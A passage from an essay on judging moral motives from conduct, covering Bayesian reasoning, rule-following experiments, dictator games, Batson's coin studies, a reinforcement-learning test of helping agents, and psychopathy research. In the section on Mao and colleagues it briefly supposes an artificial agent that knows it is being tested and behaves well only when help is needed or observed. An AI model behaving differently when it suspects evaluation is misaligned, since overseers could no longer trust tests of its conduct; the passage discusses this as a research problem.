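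A term that is directly about the owner having her money, or about not deceiving her, is harder to satisfy with only a small sacrifice. But it may still be outweighed. A finder who gives this scruple a weight of 80 will abandon it for a gain of 81. Often we want moral considerations to give way like this, since a man who let a child drown to keep a promise to be on time for dinner would be a monster. It is more troubling when they give way to a bribe.

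Suppose two judges each turn down a bribe of 100. The first regards the money as an advantage, but his dislike of corruption is worth 150 to him, so he would accept 151. The second doesn't think a bribe is any reason to decide a case either way, so he never weighs it. Many people would say that only the second judge is honest. The philosopher Joseph Raz called reasons like the second judge's "exclusionary", because they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

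A utility function can describe both judges, because it can assign different utilities to money depending on how a person got it. If bribes of every size have a utility of 0 for the second judge, and corruption has even slightly negative utility for him, he will refuse every bribe.

Another way to keep a moral motive from having a price is to cap the utility of the reward. Suppose that no amount of money could add more than 1,000 to a woman's utility, and that killing someone would subtract 10,000. Then nobody could pay her enough to kill. She can still drive to work, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on the way lowers her expected utility by only 0.01. This avoids the problem that absolute bans have with small risks. She might still kill to save her child if the child's life is worth more than 10,000 to her.

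So a motive can be a term in someone's utility without being for sale, but it may be hard to find out whether a particular motive is for sale. If nobody in town can raise more than 150, the two judges will both refuse every bribe they are offered.

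## Whether conduct can reveal the motive

Prudent and moral people are hard to tell apart wherever sanctions are likely. Both hand in a wallet they find in view of a street camera, so a witness who sees a man do it can't tell whether he is moral or merely prudent.

A short calculation makes this exact. Suppose the witness begins by thinking that the finder is equally likely to be moral or prudent. She then applies Bayes's rule, which revises a probability by comparing how likely each kind of person was to do what she saw. Under the camera both kinds were certain to return the wallet, so the probability that he is moral is now

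(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

She has learned nothing about his motive, and another hundred wallets returned under cameras would teach her nothing either.

Now suppose that a researcher leaves a wallet in the alley and secretly watches from a window. Moral finders return such wallets nine times in ten. Prudent finders return them one time in ten, perhaps because they occasionally suspect that somebody is watching. If the finder returns this one, the probability that he is moral becomes

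(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the person returned a second wallet, the probability that they are moral would rise to about 0.99, whereas if they had kept the first, it would have fallen to 0.1. The result also depends on the starting probability. In a town where only one person in ten is moral, one wallet returned from the alley raises the probability from 0.1 to just 0.5.

This calculation assumes only two kinds of finder. A man who cares about the owner and a man who dreads feeling guilty may both return nine out of ten wallets they find in the alley, and we could not tell them apart however often we watched them there.

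### Four things to vary

Suppose a man returns wallets when he would probably be caught if he kept them, the owner would suffer and everyone disapproves of keeping them. A researcher can change one of these conditions at a time, or give him more to lose by returning a wallet, and see whether he stops. The table shows what to expect if he has only one motive.

| What changes | Fear of sanctions | Concern for the owner | Respect for the rule | Wish to do what others approve of |
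|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out | Stops | Continues | Continues | May continue |
| Returning it costs more | Stops when the cost exceeds the expected sanction | Stops when the cost outweighs her loss, as he weights it | May never stop, if the rule is a constraint | Stops at some point |
| Keeping it would harm nobody | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Others think keeping it is fine | Continues if the law still punishes it | Continues | Continues | Stops |

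A researcher can test for fear of sanctions by removing the risk of detection, as Glaucon's ring does, and for concern about the owner's welfare by removing the harm to her. To detect regard for her values, the researcher would need a case like the vegetarian's soup, where she would object but never feel any worse. The researcher can test for the wish to conform by removing other people's disapproval, but has to do this where nobody is watching, because disapproval is also a sanction.

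Making a rule harder to follow shows how strong an agent's motive for following it is, but not what that motive is. A nephew who hopes for an inheritance may run more errands for his aunt than one who loves her.

A patient mimic can pass all four if he suspects he is being tested. Suppose he hopes people will eventually trust him with something worth 5,000 to him, and he would lose that chance by failing a test. If t is the probability that the wallet in the alley is a test, keeping the 100 inside is worth 100 − 5,000t to him, so he hands it in whenever t is above 0.02. For the same reason, he will be kind when somebody might get hurt, keep rules that others ignore, and accept any loss smaller than the prize he is waiting for. If mimics return wallets from the alley as often as moral people do, the witness's probability stays at 0.5, as it did under the camera.

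Researchers can try to make their tests hard to recognise, which becomes more difficult as the mimic becomes cleverer. They can also offer him more than he could hope to gain by waiting, but this soon becomes too expensive. But few people who do a ten-minute task for a dollar are hiding selfish motives for the sake of a larger gain later, so experiments can reveal more about ordinary people than about the clever sociopath.

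### Waiting at a red light

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments that varied the punishment, the harm and other people's attitudes. Most of the 14,034 participants were Americans working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Participants saw a screen with a circle, a red traffic light and a finishing line. They each started with a dollar and lost five cents every second until the circle crossed the line. They read in the instructions that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, and that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Those who ignored the light typically earned 85 cents, and those who waited earned 35. Nobody punished participants who broke the rule, no other participant saw them, and their choice affected nobody else.

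A prudent rule-follower would go straight through the light, and so would someone who cared only about other people's welfare, since waiting helped nobody. Yet 57.8 per cent of the participants waited, even after answering questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs. Among those who hadn't answered such questions, 70 per cent waited, so some people probably waited because they hadn't noticed what it would cost them.

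Habit from real roads doesn't seem to explain why people waited at the traffic light. Among 103 students in a university laboratory, 60.2 per cent waited. When Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross above a grey area and told people to wait until the cross disappeared, 59.7 per cent did.

Many participants' choices depended on what others did or thought. In one experiment people chose whether to wait at a red light in each of five situations, knowing that one would determine their pay. When at most a fifth of other people disapproved of breaking the rule, 35 per cent chose to wait, and when more than four-fifths disapproved, 56 per cent did. As the share of others who obeyed increased, the proportion who waited also rose, from about 29 to 56 per cent. In a second round of the task, about 77 per cent of participants waited if they saw nobody else, compared with 55 per cent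 if they watched six others go through the red light.

A later series of experiments repeated the basic task, then added reasons to obey one at a time. First, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then the computer also inspected some participants and took all their earnings from the task if they had broken the rule. The last column shows the share of people who chose to wait in all five situations, which differed in what others did or thought.

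| | Waited | Would wait in all five situations |
|---|---|---|
| No donation, no punishment | 54.6% | 26.9% |
| Breaking the rule loses the donation | 61% | 39% |
| Donation, and a 10% chance of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Donation, and a 90% chance of punishment | 77.8% | 57% |

If breaking the rule earns 85 cents and inspection takes all of it, breaking the rule is worth an average of 85 × (1 − p) cents, where p is the chance of inspection. Waiting is worth 35 cents, so it pays to wait only if p is above about 0.59. Prudent rule-followers who didn't mind risk would all go through the light in the first three rows and all wait in the fourth. But a 10 per cent chance of punishment made almost no difference, and raising it to 90 per cent increased waiting by 16 percentage points, so about one person in six behaved as the prudent rule-follower would. More than a fifth broke the rule even when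 they were very likely to lose everything, which was neither obedient nor prudent.

The donation increased waiting by 6.8 percentage points. Concern for others seems to have decided whether this share of people obeyed, but the figure doesn't measure how many people cared about the charity. More than half would have waited anyway, and their conduct doesn't show whether they also cared about the Red Cross. The donation was also too small to sway people whose concern was weak. Waiting cost 50 cents and gave the charity a dollar, so somebody with no respect for the rule would wait only if she valued a dollar for the charity at least half as much as a dollar of her own.

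The best estimate here is that 26.9 per cent of people respect the rule regardless of others. If those people always wait, and the different groups of participants were alike, then about half of those who waited in the basic task (0.269/0.546) would have done so whatever others did or thought. But each participant answered questions about either what others did or what others disapproved of, not both. Someone who would wait even if everyone else went through the light might not wait if they learned that nobody minded, so the true share could be lower than 26.9 per cent.

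The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports a very different result from a later run in 2021, when only 25 per cent of 381 participants waited. The researchers distrust this figure because 60 per cent of the participants seemed to be hiding their location and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. These are good reasons for doubt, but even among those new to the task, only 32 per cent waited.

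### Respect for a pointless rule

People who wait at the light give up more than half of what they could have earned to follow a rule with no apparent purpose. This counts strongly against the view that everybody follows rules only from fear of sanctions. It doesn't show that these people are moral, because they didn't owe it to anyone to wait and their waiting benefited nobody. A thoughtful moral person might well decide the rule was silly and take the money.

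The same readiness to obey could also do great harm. Gächter and colleagues point out that people follow bad social norms and have obeyed rules that required atrocities. A clerk who stamps deportation orders because the regulations require it may have the same motive as the participants who waited at the red light. Respect for rules becomes part of a moral character only if the person can also judge which rules deserve respect.

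The stakes were also small. Fifty cents is a large share of a dollar but not much money, and none of these experiments increased the amount to see when people would stop waiting. Many people who give up 50 cents to follow a rule would presumably break it to keep 5,000 dollars.

Participants may also have followed the rule only to please the experimenter, who had made it. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule is somebody's demand, so obeying the experimenter's demand is exactly what they want to study. This is a fair answer if the question is whether people obey rules without being forced to, but it is less convincing if the question is whether they respect the rule itself. A person may obey because she wants a researcher to think well of her, even if he will never know who she is.

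In *The resilience of rule compliance in a polarized society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) varied who set the rule. In a similar task, coins disappeared while people waited for a minus sign to become a plus. The 8,340 participants were Americans who took part before and after the 2024 presidential election. When the experimenter set the rule, 57.8 per cent obeyed, compared with 52.6 per cent when a supporter of their own party set it and 52.3 per cent when a supporter of the other party did. Among people who felt distant from the political opponent who set the rule, about 48 per cent still obeyed.

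Few participants can have been trying to please that opponent. Most people probably didn't think the rule was a good one either, since only a quarter of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans in a pilot said they would have imposed it. But the researchers were still running the study and paying for it, and participants may have thought that a good participant follows instructions. The experiment makes it much less likely that obedience depends on who made the rule, but it can't show how people behave when no researcher is involved.

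### Preferring not to know

Someone who wants to seem fair can avoid finding out what fairness would require. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get and the other has no say. The dictator chose between A and B:

| | Dictator gets | Other player gets, version 1 | Other player gets, version 2 |
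|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew they were playing version 1, 74 per cent chose B and gave up a dollar so that the other player would get four more. In another condition, the version had already been picked at random, and dictators could click a button to see which one it was. Clicking was free, but about half of them didn't do it. Of the dictators in this condition who were playing version 1, only 37 per cent chose B.

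Concern for the other player can't explain this drop. Suppose that a dictator gives the other player's money a weight of a. When she knows she is in version 1, A is worth 6 + a to her and B is worth 5 + 5a, so she chooses B if a is above 1/4. In the hidden condition, if she doesn't look, A is worth 6 + 3a on average. If she looks, she can choose B in version 1 and A in version 2, which is worth an average of

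0.5 × (5 + 5a) + 0.5 × (6 + 5a) = 5.5 + 5a

This is more than 6 + 3a if a is above 1/4, which is the same threshold. So anyone who would choose B out of concern when she knew the payoffs should have clicked the button. The share choosing B fell by half, so about half of the apparent generosity must have had another source.

Larson and Capra (2009), whose comment on the experiment is also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, looked for a more innocent explanation of why dictators didn't click to see the other player's payoffs. Clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, and people often judge a harmful omission less severely than a harmful act. So they made each dictator open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payoffs. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. In their baseline, 78 per cent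 of dictators chose B, but only 22 per cent did so in version 1 of the hidden condition, and 53 per cent of those in the hidden condition chose not to know. The study had 54 participants, half of whom were dictators, so each percentage of B choices rests on about nine people. Still, it is reassuring that the drop appeared again with a different method.

Fear of sanctions doesn't explain these results either, since the dictators were anonymous even when they knew the payoffs. Most of them still chose B, though a prudent agent would have taken the six dollars. In *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024), Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why hidden payoffs make people less generous. A dictator may worry less about how she looks to others, think that the norm of fairness applies less strictly, or expect to feel less guilty. They criticize the original paper for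 not separating such explanations. The difference matters for judging her motive. If she honestly believes the norm has changed, she is making a judgement about what fairness requires, but if she wants to avoid guilt, she is acting like the man who crosses the road so as not to see the wallet.

When payoffs are hidden, the other player also can't be sure whether a dictator who took the larger sum had looked. In Larson and Capra's study, most of the few dictators who looked and found themselves in version 1 took the six dollars anyway. Larson and Capra suggest that this doubt may have made them feel less guilty. In the original experiment, three-quarters of the dictators in that position chose B. They passed up an easy excuse, found out what their choice would do to a stranger, and gave up a dollar, so their conduct is better evidence of concern than that of the 74 per cent who chose B when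 they had no excuse.

### The coin

Daniel Batson's empathy experiments seemed to show that people can care about others for those others' sake. He also studied people who want to appear fair without giving anything up to be fair. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 1997, students assigned one task to themselves and another to somebody they would never meet, who would believe that the tasks had been assigned by chance. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Most students gave themselves the better task, though hardly any of them later said that this was the moral thing to do.

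Batson's group then gave students a coin and told them that most people thought tossing it was the fairest way to decide. Ten of the 20 students tossed the coin, and nine of them ended up with the better task, as did nine of the ten who hadn't tossed it. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of the students must have ignored the result or tossed again. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning that they wanted to appear moral, perhaps even to themselves, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

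In later experiments the group labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could reinterpret the result, and most of those who tossed it still gave themselves the better task. But when students sat in front of a mirror, those who tossed the coin gave the better task to the other person about half the time, as expected from a fair toss. The mirror didn't make them more likely to be caught, but it may have made it harder for them to ignore that their conduct fell short of their standards.

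These groups were very small, and we can't tell from the experiment which students cheated. Of the nine who tossed the coin and got the better task, about five probably won it fairly, and their conduct looked the same as that of the cheats. Even a student who cheated may not have tossed the coin for show. She may have meant to accept the result and lost her nerve when it went against her. Some of the students who won fairly might also have cheated if they had lost.

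### Helping across a desert

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues propose a way to compare the motives of people and artificial agents from their conduct alone. They imagine a man who volunteers for a charity to impress a woman who works there. If the charity sends her elsewhere and he stops coming, his motive becomes fairly clear. A sincere volunteer will keep coming, though he too will quit if the shifts get long enough.

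Mao and colleagues adapt their method from research on animals. An experimenter may require a rat to press a lever twice for food, then four times, then eight, and so on until it gives up. The experimenter takes the last number as a measure of how much the rat wants the food. Mao and colleagues say that one agent behaves more morally than another if its helping falls less as the burden of helping rises, provided it still responds sensibly to burdens when nothing moral is at stake. The second condition is meant to exclude agents that ignore burdens altogether, such as a volunteer who would also stand in the rain for hours to save a penny on bread.

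They tried the first half of this test on agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simple computer world. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and often failed to grasp fruit on the shrubs. The tall agent could help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for the short one. To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The wider the desert, the longer the tall agent had to go without eating to help.

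They trained three tall agents to dislike being better off than their partner. If R is an agent's recent reward, each tall agent learned to maximise

its own reward − β × (R of the tall agent − R of the short agent)

with the second part counting only when the tall agent was ahead. The weight β was 0.75 for the first agent, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. As the desert widened, the first agent consistently helped more than the second, and the third stopped helping altogether.

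The researchers had built these differences into the agents, so the experiment mainly shows that the test can detect a difference they already knew about. They say they can't yet draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition because they haven't run the second half of the test. An agent that kept crossing the desert might just be inflexible, and the researchers doubt that these agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent and crossing helped nobody.

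The formula also has a loophole like the guilt pill. An agent that dislikes being ahead can close the gap by giving its partner fruit or by eating less itself. Counting how often it helps shows which it does in this world, but if helping became difficult enough, the agent might go hungry instead and leave its partner no better off.

Mao and colleagues have added a version of the environment to Melting Pot, a public collection of test worlds for artificial agents, so other researchers can run the missing comparison. They also call for a more sensitive test, which would have to deal with agents that know they are being tested. Such an agent would meet both conditions if it expected to profit later, carrying fruit across the widest desert but taking the shortest route whenever nobody needed help.

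## What psychopathy shows about the missing ingredient

A clever sociopath who suspects he is being tested will pass the test, so experiments on conduct can't easily identify him. Psychologists can instead study people with psychopathy whose misconduct is already on record, many of them in prison. Philosophers hope that studying these people will show what a rule-follower is like without the moral ingredient, and so what that ingredient is.

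Suppose a man with psychopathy robs a pensioner. He may not know that robbery is wrong, or he may know but have no concern for his victim, as Hume and Smith would expect. He may instead respond badly to reasons of every kind, including his reasons to stay out of prison, as some Kantians suggest. These explanations lead to different predictions about how he would answer moral questions and how well he would look after himself.

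### Points on a checklist

Hare's 20-item checklist now exists in a revised version called the PCL-R. An assessor interviews the person, reads his prison or hospital records and gives him up to 2 points for each item. Researchers usually count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, describe four groups of items:

| Group | What it covers | Most points |
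|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | lack of remorse, shallow feelings, lack of empathy, refusing responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic goals | 10 |
| Antisocial | poor self-control, early behaviour problems, youth crime, breaking parole, many kinds of crime | 10 |

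Two more items, about casual sex and short marriages, belong to no group and can add 4 points.

The clever sociopath of philosophical argument might get full marks for the interpersonal and affective items. But if he is prudent and never caught, he may get nothing for lifestyle or antisocial behaviour. His total would then be at most 20, so he would not count as a psychopath. Someone with no points for the affective items could still score 32, which is enough for a diagnosis. Probably few real people have such lopsided scores, but a diagnosis clearly doesn't pick out callousness alone.

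Researchers who study students or the general public use questionnaires instead. The Levenson scale has 26 statements, 16 measuring callousness and manipulation and 10 measuring impulsiveness. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory has 154 items, few of them about crime. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, see this as an advantage, because the checklist counts misconduct such as youth crime as part of psychopathy. A score based partly on a person's crimes can't fully explain why that person commits them. A weakness of the questionnaires is that most students who fill them in have never done anything terrible.

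Some researchers doubt that the diagnosis describes a single condition. The University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma* reports that Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen examined decades of Canadian studies and found little scientific evidence for common theories about psychopathy. The Marshall Project (2025), which covered his book challenging the diagnosis, notes that Cleckley was frustrated until his death in 1984 that most researchers either rejected the idea or couldn't agree on a definition. If people reach the threshold for the diagnosis for very different reasons, their average results may not describe any of them well.

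### Hitting and talking in class

Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Psychologists call the rule about talking conventional and the rule about hitting moral. People usually also consider moral violations more serious, and explain why they are wrong by pointing to the harm they do.

A prudent rule-follower has little use for the distinction between moral and conventional rules. He avoids stealing a wallet and parking on a double yellow line because people punish both, and he would have no reason to avoid either one if it went unpunished. So if people with psychopathy see morality as he does, they might fail to tell the two kinds of rules apart.

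The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with ten men he identified as psychopaths, all patients in a secure institution. According to Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, six of the ten failed to draw the distinction as other people do. They treated conventional rules like moral ones, which was the opposite of the mistake Blair expected, and tended to say that breaking the conventional rules would be wrong whatever an authority said.

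Blair suggested that the men wanted to seem reformed so that the institution would release them. If he is right, their answers show prudence but reveal little about what they believed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another possibility, that all rules seem moral to them. Blair's famous conclusion also depends on the answers of six people.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of violations and told them that half were wrong even if no rule prohibited them, so the offenders had to choose which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

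Levy thinks they changed the question. Blair asked the men whether an act was wrong, whereas these offenders had to predict what most people would say. An anthropologist can predict which acts a village will condemn without sharing its morality. Telling the offenders how many violations belonged in each category also made the task easier, especially for those good at spotting patterns. Levy reports that intelligence explained about half of the variation in their answers, and that offenders who scored higher on the affective items did somewhat worse.

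His main objection seems right. Prudent rule-followers would do well on the forced-choice test because they need to know what makes other people angry. The test therefore shows that offenders with psychopathy can learn what others count as morally wrong, but it doesn't show whether they agree.

It isn't clear that even Blair's version measures moral understanding. Boxers consent to being punched, so permission can make hitting acceptable. Blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour is probably worse than pinching somebody, though only the pinch is a typical "moral" violation. Sackris says every attempt to repeat Blair's result has failed. But Levy counts one study of adolescents as partial support, because those with high psychopathy scores knew which violations were moral but didn't reliably say these would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them.

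### A small difference in judgement

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge case, and others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg was interested mainly in people's reasons for saying that Heinz should or shouldn't steal it. In his account of moral development, reasons based on avoiding punishment or serving one's own interests ranked lowest, and those based on universal principles such as human rights ranked highest.

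Marshall and colleagues found that people with psychopathy have only a small tendency towards the lowest stage, which is close to how the prudent rule-follower thinks. Across all the studies, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.14² ≈ 0.02). The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the overall figure of 0.14 may be too high.

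The figure also depends on what counts as unusual. Marshall and colleagues scored a willingness to sacrifice one person as a sign of abnormal judgement, though a utilitarian would say it is often right. A smaller analysis avoided this problem by looking at which considerations people thought morally relevant. People with more psychopathic traits gave less importance to harm (correlation −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). In 2017, Marshall and colleagues also found that, among 191 undergraduates, those who scored higher for callousness and manipulation gave more importance to reasons of personal interest in Kohlberg's dilemmas, but the relation was again modest.

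According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the checklist's manual describes psychopathic people as having an impaired capacity for moral reasoning. In 2020 Larsen and two colleagues reviewed about 25 years of research on people with a clinical diagnosis. Sackris reports that they found no such impairment and concluded that these people seemed "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments.

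This makes it unlikely that people with psychopathy behave badly because they don't know right from wrong. But the tests mostly involve judging imaginary cases, and someone can learn the usual verdicts by listening to other people, so a person who got every answer right might still be like the anthropologist.

### Would you do it?

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether the action proposed in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it themselves. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep.

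Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely than others to call such sacrifices acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would make them. Scoring ten points higher on callousness and manipulation raised the odds of saying "I would" by about half. This fits the idea that psychopathy affects what people are willing to do more than what they think is right.

The evidence is thin, though. Only 11 of the students were men, and all the choices were hypothetical. Tassy and colleagues found a clear relation for one question and none for the other, but didn't report a direct test of whether the two relations differed. Hauser and colleagues suspected that important differences are lost in total checklist scores. In their study of 60 German offenders, different parts of the checklist predicted opposing decisions, depending partly on whether the offenders had to think explicitly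 about the victim's feelings.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that someone in a sacrificial dilemma may choose to sacrifice one person because he cares a lot about saving several or because he doesn't much mind killing. Their model separates these two motives by adding cases in which killing would do more harm than good.

Suppose Ruth decides by the consequences half the time. When she doesn't, she follows the rule against killing with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise picks at random. Max decides by the consequences only 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows the rule with a probability of 0.14. When killing one person would save several, Ruth chooses to kill with a probability of

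0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

and Max with a probability of

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.86 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6

Ruth and Max look equally utilitarian. But when killing would do more harm than good, only the last term of each sum remains, which is 0.1 for Ruth and 0.3 for Max. Gawronski and Ng think people high in psychopathy are probably more like Max, choosing the sacrifice because causing harm bothers them less. If so, their choice doesn't show that they care more about the greater good.

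Researchers have used the same model to compare people's own standards with the standards they believe society holds. If psychopathic people knew society's standards as well as anyone and merely cared less about them, only their own standards should be unusual. Gawronski and Ng report that both kinds of standards seem to matter, so caring less may not be the whole explanation.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) looked for a subtler difference in judgement. They gave 20 offenders with psychopathy and 25 without it stories in which somebody tried and failed to hurt another person, hurt them on purpose, or hurt them by accident. The groups' judgements differed only on the accidents, which the offenders with psychopathy found more permissible. Most of us are somewhat inclined to condemn a person who causes an injury, even if she couldn't have known that she would. People who respond less to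 the victim's suffering may be less inclined to do this, and their judgement of accidents may even be fairer.

### Unfair offers and losing cards

Economic games test what people do when they have something to gain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If she is prudent and will never meet the proposer again, she should accept any offer above zero.

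Michael Koenigs and two colleagues had prisoners play the ultimatum game and the dictator game in 2010. Prisoners with psychopathy and little anxiety offered less as dictators than other prisoners, as one would expect of people with no concern for others. But they rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, giving up money to punish the people who made them. This group contained only six men. In another study the same year, Japanese students with more psychopathic traits accepted more unfair offers than other students.

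Nagel argued from people's resentment of their own mistreatment to a reason not to mistreat others. If the prisoners' behaviour is typical, psychopaths have half of what this argument needs. They object to unfairness when they are its victims but don't seem to notice it when they decide the split as dictators. However, the prisoners may simply have been angry, without thinking that anyone had a reason to be fair to them.

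Psychopathic traits also affect play in the prisoner's dilemma. James Rilling and colleagues found in 2007 that people with more of these traits cheated more often and were less likely to keep cooperating after both players had cooperated. In 2008 Andreas Mokros and colleagues found that offenders with psychopathy cooperated less than other players and earned more. A player earns more by cheating if the partner is slow to retaliate, so these results alone don't show whether the players were calculating or just impatient.

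A card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues devised in 1987 gives clearer evidence about prudence. Players turn over up to 100 cards, winning or losing money on each, and can stop whenever they like. Nine of the first ten cards win, then eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. If each card is worth 5 cents, a player who stops after 40 cards is a dollar ahead, while one who turns over all 100 is 50 cents behind. Prisoners with psychopathy played longer than other prisoners and lost more money. When the experimenters showed them a record of their results and made them wait five seconds before each new card, they did about as well as the other prisoners.

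*The emergence of psychopathy* (Blair, 2006) argues that information about punishment is less salient to people with psychopathy, perhaps for genetic reasons. The kind of punishment may matter, since Frank Schmauk found in 1970 that psychopathic prisoners were poor at learning to avoid electric shocks or disapproval but learned normally when a mistake lost them money.

This would make someone a poor prudent rule-follower. The wallet-finder under the street camera faced a 0.4 chance of losing 400 by keeping 100, and so returned the wallet. If he gave the expected sanction only half its proper weight, he would value keeping it at

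100 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 400 = 20

and would walk off with it in full view. Nobody needs a theory of morality to explain what is wrong with his decision.

Levy describes similar failures of long-term planning. One prisoner planned careers in surgery, architecture, flying and cooking without qualifications for any of them. Levy adds that higher-functioning psychopaths, whom Babiak and Hare called "snakes in suits", seem able to carry out plans over time. They come closest to the clever sociopath philosophers imagine, but researchers who recruit in prisons will seldom meet them.

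Most research on psychopathy can't isolate morality by comparing moral people with people who are only prudent, because psychopathic participants often lack both concern for others and the self-control that prudence requires. Either deficit might explain why they break a rule.

### Whether they know that it is wrong

The simplest summary of the evidence is that people with psychopathy know what is right and don't care. Maaike Cima and colleagues gave this explanation in 2010, after finding that offenders with psychopathy judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did. Marshall and colleagues think it may be the most economical account.

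Other studies support the second half of the explanation. In 1997 Blair and colleagues measured how much 18 men with psychopathy sweated when they looked at pictures. They sweated less than other men at crying faces, but just as much at threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth. According to Hauser and colleagues, psychopathic people can take another person's perspective when a task requires it, but often don't do so unprompted. A thief like this could tell you how his victim will feel if you asked him, but wouldn't think about it otherwise.

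It's less clear that psychopaths don't care about morality at all. *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents* (2026) studied young people in Saudi institutions for offenders. Those with more psychopathic traits were more delinquent, partly because they were more ready to justify harmful conduct. Someone who didn't care about right and wrong would have no need to justify himself, except to other people. But this indirect link was very weak, and a correlation can't show whether the justifications came before the crimes.

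Sackris objects to the view that psychopathy damages only moral feeling. If emotions help us decide what matters, a person with blunted emotions should also struggle to choose his food and clothes. He adds that brain research has not found a separate faculty for moral judgement that psychopathy could damage. A 2022 analysis of 25 brain-imaging studies did not reproduce any of the findings of an earlier analysis, though the two shared 16 publications. These are good reasons to doubt that the brain has a single "moral" part, but they don't rule out a weakness that shows up mainly in response to other people's distress, as in the experiment with the crying faces.

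Levy rejects the first half of the summary, that people with psychopathy fully know what is wrong. To know something you must believe it, and he thinks many of them don't believe, in the way other people do, that causing distress is wrong. They have learned which acts others condemn, as the anthropologist has learned the rules of the village. She stops following those rules when she goes home, because her only reason to follow them was that the villagers accepted them.

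This is a good description of the prudent rule-follower, but it may not fit the typical person with psychopathy. Levy predicts that if researchers ask the right questions and remove the incentive to seem reformed, psychopathic people will deny that some moral rules bind them. The students in Tassy and colleagues' study answered anonymously, so they had little reason to pretend, yet those with more psychopathic traits still gave ordinary answers about what was acceptable. But few of them can have been anything like Levy's examples, such as the man who had robbed vulnerable old women and said that they "got their money's worth" from his attentions.

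### Kennett's argument from autism

If psychopathy shows a lack of concern, sentimentalists seem to have found the missing ingredient. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued against this conclusion in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002):

1. Autistic people and people with psychopathy both lack empathy.
2. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious, and work hard to find out what they ought to do.
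3. People with psychopathy are not like this.
4. So a lack of empathy can't be what stops people with psychopathy from being moral.

Kennett thought conscientious autistic people were moved by a concern to act on good reasons, much as Kant says a moral person is. An autistic man who doesn't notice that his colleague is upset may still ask her what is wrong, because he believes he ought to take her feelings into account. On this view, people with psychopathy lack that concern. This would also explain why they plan badly, since they ignore reasons to protect their own future as well as reasons to protect other people.

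Most of the later doubts are about the first step. "Empathy" can mean working out what another person thinks or feels, or it can mean being moved by their feelings. Many autistic people find the first difficult but are upset when they learn that someone is suffering, while people with psychopathy may be good at working out what others feel but not be moved by it. If so, the two groups don't lack the same thing, and autistic people's kindness may come from concern for others after all.

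Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found in 2010 that weaker brain responses to another person's pain were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, but many don't have it. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people, but people don't usually conclude from this that non-autistic people lack empathy in general.

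Kennett's argument still counts against a cruder form of sentimentalism, because a person can be moral without quick intuitions about other people's feelings. Explicit reasoning can provide much of what those intuitions would. But the autistic man who asks his colleague what is wrong may want to know because he cares about her.

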